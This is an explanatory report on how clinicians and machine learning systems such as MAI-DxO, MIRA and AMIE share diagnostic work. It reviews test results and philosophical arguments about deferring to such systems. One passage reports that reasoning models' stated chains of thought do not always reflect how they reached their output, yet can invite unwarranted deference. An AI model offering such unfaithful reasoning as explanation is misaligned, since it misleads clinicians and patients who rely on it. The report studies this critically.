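# Epistemic roles of clinicians and machine learning systems in medical decisions

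## How clinicians and machine learning systems reach a diagnosis

For most of the history of medicine, clinicians (doctors, nurses and other professionals who assess and treat patients) did all the work of diagnosis. They gathered the evidence, proposed an explanation, checked it and decided what to do. These tasks are examples of epistemic roles, the parts that a person or system plays in forming a judgement. Machine learning systems, which derive their rules from large numbers of examples, can now do some of this work, and in tests a few do all of it. This report is about how clinicians and systems should divide these roles when both assess the same patient.

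In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued in the journal *Science* that researchers should test diagnostic machines on difficult written cases, and researchers have done so ever since, as Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. For much of that time the machines did so poorly that researchers could reasonably leave doctors out of the comparison, but that is no longer reasonable.

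### From complaint to diagnosis

A 29-year-old woman is admitted to hospital with a sore throat and a bleeding swelling beside her tonsil, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses her case, from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, to show how a diagnostician works. The doctor takes a history (what happened and when, her past illnesses, where she has travelled), examines her, and then draws up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. Some conditions rank high because they are likely, while others, called "cannot-miss" diagnoses, are listed because missing them would be disastrous.

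A good doctor then picks tests for how well they separate the leading candidates. Each result moves some conditions up the list and others down, and prompts another question or test. In this woman's case, the questions became narrower, suspicion settled on a cancer, and imaging, a biopsy and specialist studies led to the final diagnosis. Much of the skill lies in knowing which question is worth asking next, given its cost and what the patient has to go through, and in knowing when to stop. Stopping too soon is called premature closure. A related fault is anchoring, in which the first opinion a doctor encounters influences everything that follows.

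The whole diagnostic process depends on clinical judgement, in which a clinician weighs evidence, experience and the patient's situation to decide what is wrong and what to do. In the essay *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies*, the philosopher of technology Grote (2021) lists the ingredients of clinical judgement as implicit knowledge, rules of thumb and some statistics.

### Three kinds of system

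An image classifier learns from labeled pictures, such as photographs of retinas that specialists have marked as diseased or healthy. The program processes each picture as a grid of numbers, passing them through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a single number between 0 and 1. The multipliers, called weights, may number in the millions and start close to random. During training, the program compares its output with the label and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, over many thousands of pictures. The weights then stay fixed when the program processes a new patient's picture. Someone must still choose the threshold above which the output counts as "disease". A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms.

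A risk score estimates how likely an event is, such as death or kidney failure within some period, from facts in the patient's record. The simplest are sums that a doctor can do at the bedside. CURB-65, a pneumonia score, gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more, and doctors use the total to help decide whether the patient can go home. Machine learning versions do the same with far more variables and a formula that a computer has fitted to data from past patients. Grote mentions models that predict circulatory or kidney failure in intensive care early enough for doctors to step in.

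A large language model has much broader training than a system built for one disease. Its developers train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further on answers that people or automatic checks have rated. A doctor can type in a case and get a differential diagnosis with reasons, a suggested test or a letter to the patient. So-called reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, generate intermediate steps before the final answer.

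Developers also build systems that give these models tools or assign them roles. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, which connects a language model to a mock hospital record system through eleven tools. MIRA can question a patient by chat, order tests, prescribe drugs and arrange an admission, choosing from more than 85,000 options. Nori and colleagues introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates their probabilities, the second picks tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

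### What an accuracy figure contains

Suppose a system assesses 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease in question. The numbers are invented.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| System clears the patient | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a system screens 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick, it might flag 90 of the sick patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of sick patients the system flags, in this case 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, in this case 810 of 900, which is also 90%. Only half of the 180 flagged patients are sick. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones nine to one, so a 10% error rate among the healthy produces as many flags as a 90% success rate among the sick.

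Doctors describe this as a move from a pretest to a posttest probability. Before the system ran, any one of these patients had a 10% chance of having the disease. After a flag the chance is

(sensitivity × pretest) / (sensitivity × pretest + (1 − specificity) × (1 − pretest)) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%.

If a system correctly flags 90% of patients who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't, the meaning of its results still depends on how common the disease is. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a flagged patient has a 50% chance of having it, and a cleared patient has a chance of about 1.2% (10 in 820). In a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 have it, the same system would raise 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so a flagged patient would have about an 8% chance of having it. A system's usefulness therefore depends on where people use it as well as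 on its accuracy.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual frequency. If a well-calibrated system gives a group of patients an 80% chance of having a disease, about 80% of them turn out to have it. A system can have high sensitivity and specificity but poor calibration. Suppose the developers had trained the system above on a collection in which half the patients were sick. A flag would be right nine times in ten in that collection, so labeling it "90% likely" would be accurate. The same label would be badly wrong for the 1,000 patients in the table.

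Clinicians are not consistently well calibrated either. Brodeur and colleagues gave language models five primary care cases in which 553 practitioners had already estimated the probability of disease before and after a test. An expert panel had drawn the reference probabilities from the medical literature. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than the models'. On a case of possible cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart), o1-preview, an early version of o1, came much closer than the clinicians to the reference probability after the test.

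All of these measures assume that someone knows which patients are really sick. Researchers call this reference answer the "ground truth", though it can be wrong. It may be a biopsy result, a panel's verdict or the code a hospital entered at discharge. Ferber and colleagues used the discharge code, and a senior physician who rechecked 90 of their cases confirmed all 90. But clinicians who reviewed 71 emergency records from one of Microsoft's tests corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026).

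In a smaller experiment, Ferber and colleagues constructed 80 cases of pneumonia or pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and had MIRA recommend admission or discharge. They judged its recommendations against those implied by CURB-65 for pneumonia and a similar score for embolism. MIRA recommended admission for every patient who needed it, a sensitivity of 100%. Its specificity for embolism was only 70%, because it also recommended admission for 6 of the 20 patients who could have gone home. Whether those extra admissions are worthwhile depends on the cost of a hospital bed and the harm from a missed clot.

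### Systems alone against physicians alone

Four comparisons that *Science* and *Nature* published in 2026 set the current standard. Language models matched or outperformed clinicians in all four, but the tasks differed considerably.

The hardest test cases come from the *New England Journal*'s series of clinicopathological conferences, which are real cases that specialists chose because they were puzzling. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 of them, each as a full write-up. The model included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%.

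MAI-DxO was tested on a harder version of the task, which Nori and colleagues describe. The physician or system being tested sees two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. A second language model holds the case file and releases a finding only in answer to a specific request. If the real patient never had the requested test, the model generates a plausible result. Physicians checked 508 of these replies and found none that gave the diagnosis away. A third model marks the final answer against a rubric that physicians wrote. In the version that *Science* published in October 2026, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of 304 cases correctly and generalist physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The physicians could consult reference works.

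The gap is large, but the 36% is the score of generalists working alone on specialist problems. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams, and the comparison included neither. Most of the machine's score comes from GPT-5, the underlying OpenAI model, which reached 78.9% with a short, plain prompt. Adding the panel of virtual doctors raised the score by about four points and cut roughly $3,000 from an estimated testing cost of $8,400 per case.

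On 325 emergency cases, which are more ordinary, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%, IBTimes UK reports. Ferber and colleagues similarly compared MIRA with physicians on 311 cases covering eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. A language model played the patient and answered only from the history in the real patient's notes. MIRA was right in 87.8% of cases. Four board-certified physicians using the same interface were right in 78.1%, and a mixed group of six, mostly doctors still in training, in 71.1%.

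Physicians scored 47% in one contest and 78% in the other, although both sets of cases came from the records of one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, so the set-up evidently matters a great deal. Ferber and colleagues wanted cases that a doctor could solve with the first day's evidence, so they kept only patients whose treating doctors had reached the discharge diagnosis in the emergency department. The physicians in the experiment missed more than a fifth of these cases, and some of that shortfall probably comes from the format. They could not see the patient, and they had to choose from 246 separate blood tests without the ready-made panels that hospitals use. The board-certified physicians ordered 28.3% of the blood tests in the original record, against MIRA's 51.1%. Picking tests one by one from a long menu is tedious for a person but very easy for a program.

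Treatment has had less attention than diagnosis. Liévin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, tested AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, against 21 primary care physicians on 100 multi-visit scenarios with actors as patients. Specialists who graded the plans without knowing their source found AMIE non-inferior overall, meaning that it was not worse than the physicians by more than a margin fixed in advance. They rated its plans as more precise and closer to clinical guidelines. For the first visit, they judged 95% of AMIE's plans appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians', according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*. But the scenarios followed British guidelines and AMIE could retrieve guidelines as it worked, which gave it some advantage on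 closeness to guidelines. The physicians also had to consult by text chat, which they were not used to.

In a study described in the same supplement, researchers tested 31 language models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. The models' recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, which is a reason for caution about averages. A model's score on medical knowledge tests only moderately predicted how safe it was.

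Brodeur and colleagues ran the test closest to clinical practice. They gave o1 and two senior physicians the text of the records of 76 patients from Beth Israel's emergency department, as it stood at three points: on arrival, after the first doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each produced up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing whose they were, and when asked to guess, mostly said they could not tell. On arrival, when the record held the least information, o1's list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it for 51 of the 76 patients, and the physicians' lists did for 42 and 38. At admission, o1's list did so for 81.6% of patients and the physicians' lists for 78.9% and 69.7%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

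This study has the best design of these because nobody had tidied the notes beforehand, but it is small. Its two physicians were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues add that an emergency doctor's main decisions are often about who needs care first and where each patient should go, and only sometimes about the exact diagnosis. The model also did not outperform the physicians on every measure, since on a set of teaching cases it listed the cannot-miss diagnoses about as often as they did, with no significant difference.

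Tests with real patients have begun. Inc. Russia reports that in October 2026 Google and Beth Israel published a study in *The Lancet* in which AMIE took part in urgent-care visits while doctors watched. Microsoft plans to run MAI-DxO alongside ordinary care at Beth Israel.

### Grote's complaint

Grote wrote before any of these systems existed. He criticized the studies, beginning in 2016, that compared image classifiers with specialists and found the classifiers as good or better. He argued that the comparisons favored the classifiers, because the specialists had to judge from the image alone, without the patient's records, their usual instruments or a chance to talk to the patient. He also argued that, by treating doctors and algorithms as rivals, the studies could not show how the two work together, although most researchers in the field agreed that the algorithms were there to support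 doctors.

The newer tests partly answer his first objection, because MIRA and MAI-DxO have to request their evidence, and the physicians could request it too. But all of it still arrives as text. A doctor at the bedside notices that a patient is grey, short of breath or frightened. Brodeur and colleagues concede that their design leaves out such signals for both the physicians and the model. This puts the physicians at a greater disadvantage, because they would have used those signals.

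Testing a diagnostic system against physicians shows how accurate each is alone, but not whether they make mistakes on the same cases, which limits how much they could gain by working together. In the study by Ferber and colleagues, MIRA was wrong on about 38 of 311 cases and the board-certified physicians on about 68. These totals would be the same in either of two extreme cases. If all of MIRA's errors fell on cases that the physicians also missed, consulting the physicians would add nothing. If none did, at least one side was right in every case, and someone who always knew which side to believe would never be wrong. Solo accuracy still matters, because a system that did badly alone would hardly be worth a doctor's time, and in a place with no doctor its solo score is the one that counts.

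Grote expected doctors and algorithms to make different errors because they reason differently. Algorithms falter on data unlike those they were trained on, and doctors are poor at calculating risks. In *How competitors become collaborators* (2022), he and Philipp Berens went on to ask what each side would have to change, and other researchers have since run trials in which physicians had access to the model. A hospital with both a doctor and a system that can work up the same patient has to decide who gathers the evidence, who proposes a diagnosis, who checks it, and whose view stands when they differ.

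## Epistemic authority: whose judgement deserves to be believed

Philosophers call someone an epistemic authority on a question when their judgement is worth adopting because of what they know or how they come to know it. A patient who cannot read a heart trace and accepts a cardiologist's reading treats the cardiologist as an epistemic authority. For a long time the debate concerned only people, such as patients and doctors, pupils and teachers, or believers and churches. Some machine learning systems now outperform doctors on some tasks, so a doctor may be in the same position relative to a system as a patient is relative to a doctor.

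### Accuracy, expertise and authority

A source can be accurate without being an authority. Accuracy is how often its answers are right, while authority is a relation between two parties in which one has reason to adopt the other's view. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) observes that people rely on calculators, clocks and maps without crediting them with expertise or judgement. In one of its examples, a washing machine keeps underestimating how long its cycle will take, and the owner learns how much to rely on the estimates by comparing them with the real finishing times.

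Expertise also differs from authority. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) says that an expert must know a subject better than most people in the community, while an authority need only know it much better than the person who is asking. A second-year medical student is no expert, but she may be an authority on anatomy for her grandfather. Lange takes from the philosopher Christoph Jäger the definition that one person is an authority for another in a given subject, at a given time and for a given goal, if the first is in a much better position to know and the second correctly believes that the first is able and willing to help. A dermatologist's authority on rashes therefore does not extend to heart murmurs, and a doctor who stops keeping up with the field can lose her authority in it.

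### Replacing one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski gave the strongest account of what authority demands of other people. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she explained that she wrote her 2012 book to defend belief on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, against the modern ideal of self-reliance. She borrowed the idea of a preemptive reason, which replaces a person's other reasons instead of adding to them, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Her preemption thesis holds that someone who recognizes an authority and learns what the authority believes should believe it for that reason alone, setting aside all their own reasons for and against.

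Suppose a man thinks his chest pain comes from a pulled muscle, because he moved a sofa yesterday, and a cardiologist tells him it comes from his heart. On Zagzebski's view, the cardiologist's judgement should replace his own reasoning about the sofa rather than be weighed against it.

The case for always deferring to an expert rests on track records. Suppose a cardiologist answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions about chest pain correctly and her patient answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 56, only the cardiologist on 34, only the patient on 4, and neither on 6. If the patient always adopts her answer, he is right 90 times. If he keeps his own answer in half of the 38 disagreements, chosen at random, he is right only 75 times on average (56 + 17 + 2). He could beat 90 only if he kept his own answer mostly in the four cases where he is right and she is wrong, and the argument assumes that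 he cannot identify them.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that an authority's view replaces other reasons, but thinks this does not distinguish authority from trust, which does the same. Parents who install cameras to check on a babysitter, for example, do not trust the babysitter. Keren thinks the difference is that a trustworthy person's word permits others to stop weighing the evidence, whereas an authority's word obliges them to. A doctor can take a patient's word for when the pain began, but would do nothing wrong by checking. On this account, a layperson who sets aside the cardiologist's reading and works out the answer for himself is being irresponsible.

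Keren also separates epistemic authority from the power to decide. If a government orders drivers to keep left, the order gives them a new reason to keep left. Nobody can create a reason for belief in that way. A doctor who has good grounds for thinking a lump benign can pass them on to her patient, but if she has none, her word gives the patient only a misleading reason to think it benign. Hospital rules can therefore settle who signs the treatment order without settling whose diagnosis anyone should believe.

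Critics find the preemption thesis too demanding because it could require someone to hold a belief against a mass of evidence they can plainly see. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger called the approach "Hobbesian", after the philosopher of absolute government. He added that people often go to an authority to understand something, and a person who has discarded all their own reasons has little left to connect the new belief to.

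### Authority as mastery of a method

Popowicz (2021) starts *Doctor Knows Best* with his visit to a dermatologist about scaly patches spreading over his arms. He suspected his new foam mattress, but the dermatologist told him, "Forget about the mattress," and he dropped the idea. Popowicz thinks the dermatologist had real authority over him, but that Zagzebski misdescribes that authority.

On Popowicz's account, a doctor's authority comes from mastering a good method of inquiry. The doctor has the skill to carry out the inquiry and enough access to the evidence. The patient has little or none of this skill, but values the answers and recognizes that the doctor can find them. This authority mainly covers questions about how to reason, such as what counts as a good reason, how strong the evidence is, and how to look for an answer. A dermatologist, for example, can tell a patient that a new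 mattress is poor evidence for his kind of rash. The patient then keeps his reasons but weighs them differently, and he can still bring evidence that the doctor did not have.

This suits medicine, because the right treatment for a person depends partly on what that person wants, and a doctor has no special knowledge of that. It also changes what a machine would need to count as an authority. On Zagzebski's track-record argument, a long run of better answers is most of what it would need. On Popowicz's account, the machine would also have to be good at the inquiry itself and able to guide someone else through it.

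### The argument for deference

Deference means that a clinician adopts the system's view in place of their own. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, give the standard argument that clinicians will owe it to future systems:

1. The system is more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than the clinician on the question at hand.
2. A clinician who knows of such a source ought to bring their verdict into line with it.
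3. So the clinician ought to bring their verdict into line with the system's.

Some argue that clinicians should defer to a more accurate system for the same reason they defer to specialists. A general practitioner who is unsure about a brain scan should adopt the radiologist's reading, because the radiologist knows more and is right more often. If a system outperforms the radiologist on every measure on which the radiologist outperforms the general practitioner, the radiologist should adopt the system's reading for the same reason.

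Bjerring and Busch say the duty holds "everything being equal". They mention two things that might override it, but set both aside: practical know-how that nobody can encode in a system, and a patient's right to refuse a diagnosis that relies on AI. Their argument also assumes that developers have fixed the faults of current systems, and it depends heavily on the further assumption that the systems have more information than even expert clinicians do.

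They themselves worry about what happens to the patient. They imagine a network trained on millions of records to predict an aggressive breast cancer, using hundreds of variables whose link to the disease nobody can explain. It gives a patient called Mary a 92% risk, and her doctor defers to it and tells her the news. When Mary asks why *her* risk is so high, the doctor can only reply that the system is very accurate. Suppose the system then ranks removal of both breasts as the treatment most likely to succeed, and gives a low rank to the hormonal treatment that Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each but cannot tell her why one should work so much better than the other.

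Patient-centered medicine holds that doctor and patient should decide together on the basis of information that both understand. Bjerring and Busch conclude that a doctor cannot meet this ideal while deferring to an opaque system, meaning one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The problem, in their view, is that the patient lacks an explanation. Her values are not the obstacle, because she and her doctor can look for another treatment if the system's preferred one conflicts with what she cares about.

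The worry does not refute the argument for deference, since Mary's doctor may be right to believe the 92% figure and still be unable to do the rest of the job. Bjerring and Busch accept this and say they are describing a conflict without resolving it. Anyone who rejects the argument's conclusion has to reject one of its premises.

### Is the system more reliable?

Bjerring and Busch's best evidence that machine learning systems outperform clinicians was thin when they wrote. In one study they cite, a system that decided how urgently to refer patients with retinal disease had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. They acknowledge in a note that the gap narrowed considerably once clinicians had the patient's history and clinical notes. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies said to show such systems surpassing clinicians. Only a tiny fraction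 of those studies had a design that could support the claim.

That review covered an older generation of systems. MIRA and MAI-DxO have since outperformed physicians on hundreds of cases in which both sides could ask for evidence, so badly designed comparisons of image classifiers are no longer grounds for rejecting the premise.

However, the premise is about the question at hand, and a good average does not guarantee that it holds. The invented system in the previous section was right about half of the patients it flagged in one clinic and about 8% in another, although the system had not changed. Lack and colleagues describe a related mistake, the fallacy of composition, in which people infer broad ability from success on a narrow task. For example, a hospital might assume that a program that detects pneumonia well on chest scans would also do well on rarer diseases or a different population.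 Lange thinks that few current systems would qualify as authorities, because developers would have to show sustained accuracy in a defined area, keep checking it, and give users a way to notice failures. In Lange's view, narrow imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest.

### Does following mean replacing?

If the system is more reliable for this kind of patient, the claim that a clinician should follow it could mean that its output should replace all the clinician's other reasons, as Zagzebski's thesis would suggest. It could also mean that the clinician should treat the output as one strong reason among others.

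Lange argues against replacing one's own reasons with a machine's judgement, because the usual drawbacks of deferring in this way are worse with machines. A doctor who defers to a colleague can ask for the reasoning and may notice hesitation, but one who defers to an opaque classifier gives up their own reasons and receives none in return. Users may also assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their own observations into account. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians saw a system's outputs with explanations. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some clinicians said that "the model must know something I don't".

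Lange proposes instead that clinicians defer to the system unless the question lies outside the area in which it has been shown to be reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the clinician has reasons that are plausibly not reflected in the system's output. Lange calls this a "total evidence" view, but it is closer to Zagzebski's view than the name suggests, because a clinician who finds none of these exceptions adopts the output.

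Most cases depend on the last exception, because a clinician at the bedside nearly always has some fact that the system lacks. If any such fact were enough, the default would never apply. Popowicz mentions a defense of preemption based on double counting. An authority has presumably considered the relevant evidence already, so a person who adds their own reasons may count the same evidence twice. A doctor's suspicion of a clot adds little if it is based on a blood result that the system also processed, but it is new evidence if it is based on a swollen calf that nobody has recorded. To tell the two apart, a clinician has to know what went into the system, which is much easier to find out than how the system combined it.

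### Can a system be an authority at all?

Other philosophers accept that AI systems can be more accurate but deny that this gives them authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities, and that AI systems have neither. As Kerasidou and Kerasidou summarize the argument in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (2025), understanding involves recognizing that something is true, appreciating why that matters, and being able to act on it. *New Publication*, a notice of the paper from Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, adds that the conclusion covers large language models, and that AI can hold only a weak authority in certain contexts.

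Ferrario and colleagues hold that when a person successfully makes a system part of their own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. On this view, people should trust the clinician working with the system.

The argument for deference requires only that the system be right more often than the clinician, not that it understand anything. Lange, following the philosopher Rico Hauswald, holds that authority depends on being in a better position to provide reliable information and does not require beliefs. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, similarly argue that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If they are right, a clinician who sees that a system has a better track record still has a reason to follow it, even though Ferrario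 and colleagues have shown that machines are not experts in the full human sense.

The other difficulty is that the idea of a hybrid agent offers no guidance when the clinician's judgement conflicts with the system's output. If a clinician thinks that a patient has pneumonia but the system's output favors a clot, saying that the pair has authority does not settle which diagnosis to believe.

### Causes and correlations

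Kerasidou and Kerasidou reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They adopt Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from the method, and then argue that medicine and machine learning use different methods. Medical researchers form hypotheses about causes and test them, ideally in randomized trials, which assign patients to a treatment by chance. Machine learning systems find correlations in large amounts of data without needing a theory of the disease. Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that as long as medicine aims to find out why something is so, as well as what is so, a machine learning system can be a useful tool, like a stethoscope or a scanner, but not an authority in medicine.

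The ethicist Alex John London had already challenged this view in a 2019 paper, arguing that when nobody can follow how a system works, its results should matter more than an explanation of how it gets them. He compared such systems to the many medical treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. The usual example is lithium, which doctors kept prescribing to stabilize mood because it helped.

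Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that gaps in medicine's causal knowledge do not justify giving up the search for causes. Doctors and researchers treat a missing mechanism as a problem to work on, and run trials partly for that purpose. Following the philosopher Alvarado, they add that the fact that something works may be a practical reason to use it, but is not a reason to think it true.

Their mention of trials supports London's position more than their own. A randomized trial can show that a drug causes improvement even if the mechanism remains unknown, so doctors can know what effects lithium has without knowing how it produces them. Researchers can test a diagnostic system in the same way, by randomly assigning patients to care with or without it. Lack and colleagues, restating London, say that the evidence that justifies using a drug comes from good clinical studies, and that the same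 kind of study could justify using an AI system. A record of success also gives us reason to believe a source, as well as a practical reason to use it. If a source has been right about 95 of the last 100 similar patients, that is evidence that it will be right about the next one, and some philosophers hold that a justified belief requires only this kind of reliability.

The distinction between causes and correlations still matters, more for treatment than for diagnosis. A correlation can be a good guide to whether a retina shows disease, but deciding whether to give a drug requires knowing what effect it would have. Suppose doctors reserve a drug for their sickest patients. A program that learned from their records would correctly associate the drug with death, but that association would be a poor guide to whether anyone should take it. Kerasidou and Kerasidou therefore have good reason to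 be wary of treatment advice from a system that only predicts, unless someone has tested the effects of following it.

Bjerring and Busch reply to London that even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can tell a patient who took part in the trials, how researchers measured the effect and how large it was. They think a black-box system may offer nothing comparable, because its output could depend on a meaningless mixture of variables such as coffee consumption, hair color and trips to Italy. But a developer can also report which patients took part in a test of the system and how often it was wrong, and Mary's doctor could give her those facts. The doctor could not tell her why the system gave this particular result for her, but a doctor who prescribes lithium often cannot say why it works in one patient and fails in another. There is still a difference between the drug and the system,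 but it is smaller than Bjerring and Busch suggest.

Calling a system a tool also fits some systems badly. A stethoscope makes a heartbeat louder and the doctor decides what it means, whereas a classifier provides the conclusion. Kerasidou and Kerasidou themselves note that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments and technology, has approved a skin cancer detection system that can work autonomously. Clinicians, though, seem to prefer the tool view. For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) asked obstetricians and midwives about AI that interprets recordings of a baby's heartbeat. These clinicians wanted the AI to be reliable and were willing to include it in their decisions, but did not regard it as an authority that could require them to change their minds.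 This shows how clinicians see their position, but not whether they are right.

### When the system produces reasons

Most of these arguments were made about classifiers and risk scores, which return a number or a label. A large language model can return a page of reasons. This seems at first to solve Mary's problem, because her doctor would have something to tell her.

Lack and colleagues think that showing users a reasoning model's chain of thought can encourage unwarranted deference. The model generates these intermediate steps mainly to improve its answer, and studies have found that they do not always reflect how it arrived at its output. Users often see only a summary, which a smaller model may have written. Yet the text looks like someone thinking, so the system seems like something a user could defer to. Lack and colleagues do not think this alone makes people defer, since people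 would not ask just any thinking person to calculate a drug dose. People defer when they also believe that the system knows more or reasons better than they do, and machines' reputation for precision and objectivity encourages that belief. Lack and colleagues therefore want developers to stop presenting such text to users as an explanation, and they cite evidence that explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong advice. In experiments on skin disease that they describe, laypeople who saw explanations, including some written by a language model, became more prone to accept the system's suggestions uncritically, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

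Part of this criticism sets too high a standard. A doctor's stated reasons are also an imperfect record of how the doctor reached a diagnosis, and Kerasidou and Kerasidou concede that nobody knows exactly how doctors' minds work when they make one. Colleagues find the reasons useful because they can check them. If a language model's output suggests pancreatitis and cites a raised lipase (a pancreatic enzyme), a doctor can look up the lipase result and consider whether it supports the diagnosis, whatever went on inside the model. The check works only if someone carries it out and medicine has the relevant knowledge. Mary's case assumes that medicine lacks that knowledge. A language model could still produce fluent reasons for the 92% figure, but they would be guesswork, and Mary would be better off with a doctor who admitted that nobody knows.

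Language models also weaken the contrast that Kerasidou and Kerasidou draw between two methods. A retina classifier does nothing that resembles a medical investigation, whereas MIRA and MAI-DxO work through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. Their underlying models learned from correlations in text, but on a case the systems follow the procedure that doctors learn. By Popowicz's standard, which concerns skill in a method of inquiry, such systems are much better candidates for authority than a classifier.

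Such a system would not be an authority for everyone, though. Popowicz requires that the other person lack the skill or have far less of it. A patient at home easily meets that condition, and a newly qualified doctor facing a rare disease may meet it too. An experienced specialist does not, at least until a system is far better than the specialist at the whole inquiry. Popowicz also requires that the authority have enough access to the evidence. In their tests, MIRA and MAI-DxO received written findings on request, whereas on a ward someone must first notice a sign such as a swollen calf and record it.

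## What clinicians know that models do not, and the reverse

If nobody records a patient's swollen calf, the model has less evidence than the doctor who saw it. Clinicians and models also combine evidence by different methods and make different errors. Both lack information about how much a particular patient would mind a particular harm, and no quantity of records contains it.

### Four kinds of gap

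Clinicians and models each have evidence the other lacks. A clinician can look at the patient, listen, and ask another question. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give the example of a patient who arrives at an emergency department bleeding from the gut. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the risk score that hospitals commonly use for such patients does not include them. The patient's record may not mention them either, but the doctor can ask. Relevant information that only one party has is called private information.

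Models can learn from far more cases than any one doctor will see. Pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous rise in pressure in the arteries of the lungs, is so rare that Britain had only about 7,000 diagnosed patients in 2017, and most family doctors have no patient with it. Almost half of patients waited more than a year for the diagnosis. *(De)troubling transparency* (Winter and Carusi, 2022) follows clinicians and developers at a British referral center as they build a program to screen for the disease using national hospital records.

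Clinicians and models would use different methods even with identical evidence. A clinician picks out a few telling findings, compares them with remembered patients, and reasons about what is going on in the body. A formula gives every variable a fixed weight. Alur and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show that a doctor can therefore be less accurate than a formula and still know something it leaves out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that blood results move a patient's true danger up or down by 3 points, and that the facts the patient reports move it up or down by 1. A formula that uses only the blood results is always off by 1 point. A doctor who uses both, but counts each as a good or bad sign worth one point, is always off by 2. Yet anyone who had both the blood results and the doctor's verdict could work out what the patient had reported and get the danger exactly right.

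Clinicians and models also make different kinds of errors. A doctor who has recently missed a heart attack may order tests for everyone with chest pain for the next month, while a colleague's practice stays the same. A model's output does not depend on what happened last week, but if it has learned a mistake, it repeats that mistake for every patient of the same kind.

More data would narrow these three gaps but would not settle questions of value. Records can show how often surgery for a slipped disc relieves the pain, but someone has to ask the patient whether they would rather live with the pain than risk the operation.

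### The broken leg

Much of the thinking about private information goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared the predictions of experts with those of simple formulas. The formulas usually did as well or better. Aegisdottir (2006) found further support for this in 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the strictest set of comparisons, the statistical methods were 13% more accurate. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout turn this into a rule for predicting human behavior: formulas are at least as reliable as experts "when based on the same evidence".

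In Meehl's best-known example, a person has evidence that a formula lacks. The formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with 90%, although the formula has no variable for broken legs and researchers would struggle to find enough professors with broken legs to add one.

The example works because the fact is certain, its effect is almost certain, and it is too rare for the formula to have covered it. Medicine has similar cases. The pneumonia score CURB-65 may classify a young woman with normal breathing and blood pressure as safe to treat at home. If she cannot swallow, she cannot take antibiotic tablets there, and the doctor is right to keep her in hospital.

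Meehl did not mean the broken-leg example as a general license to override formulas. Most reasons for setting a formula aside are much weaker than a broken leg. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that experts who were free to depart from a formula's result found too many exceptions and did worse than if they had followed it.

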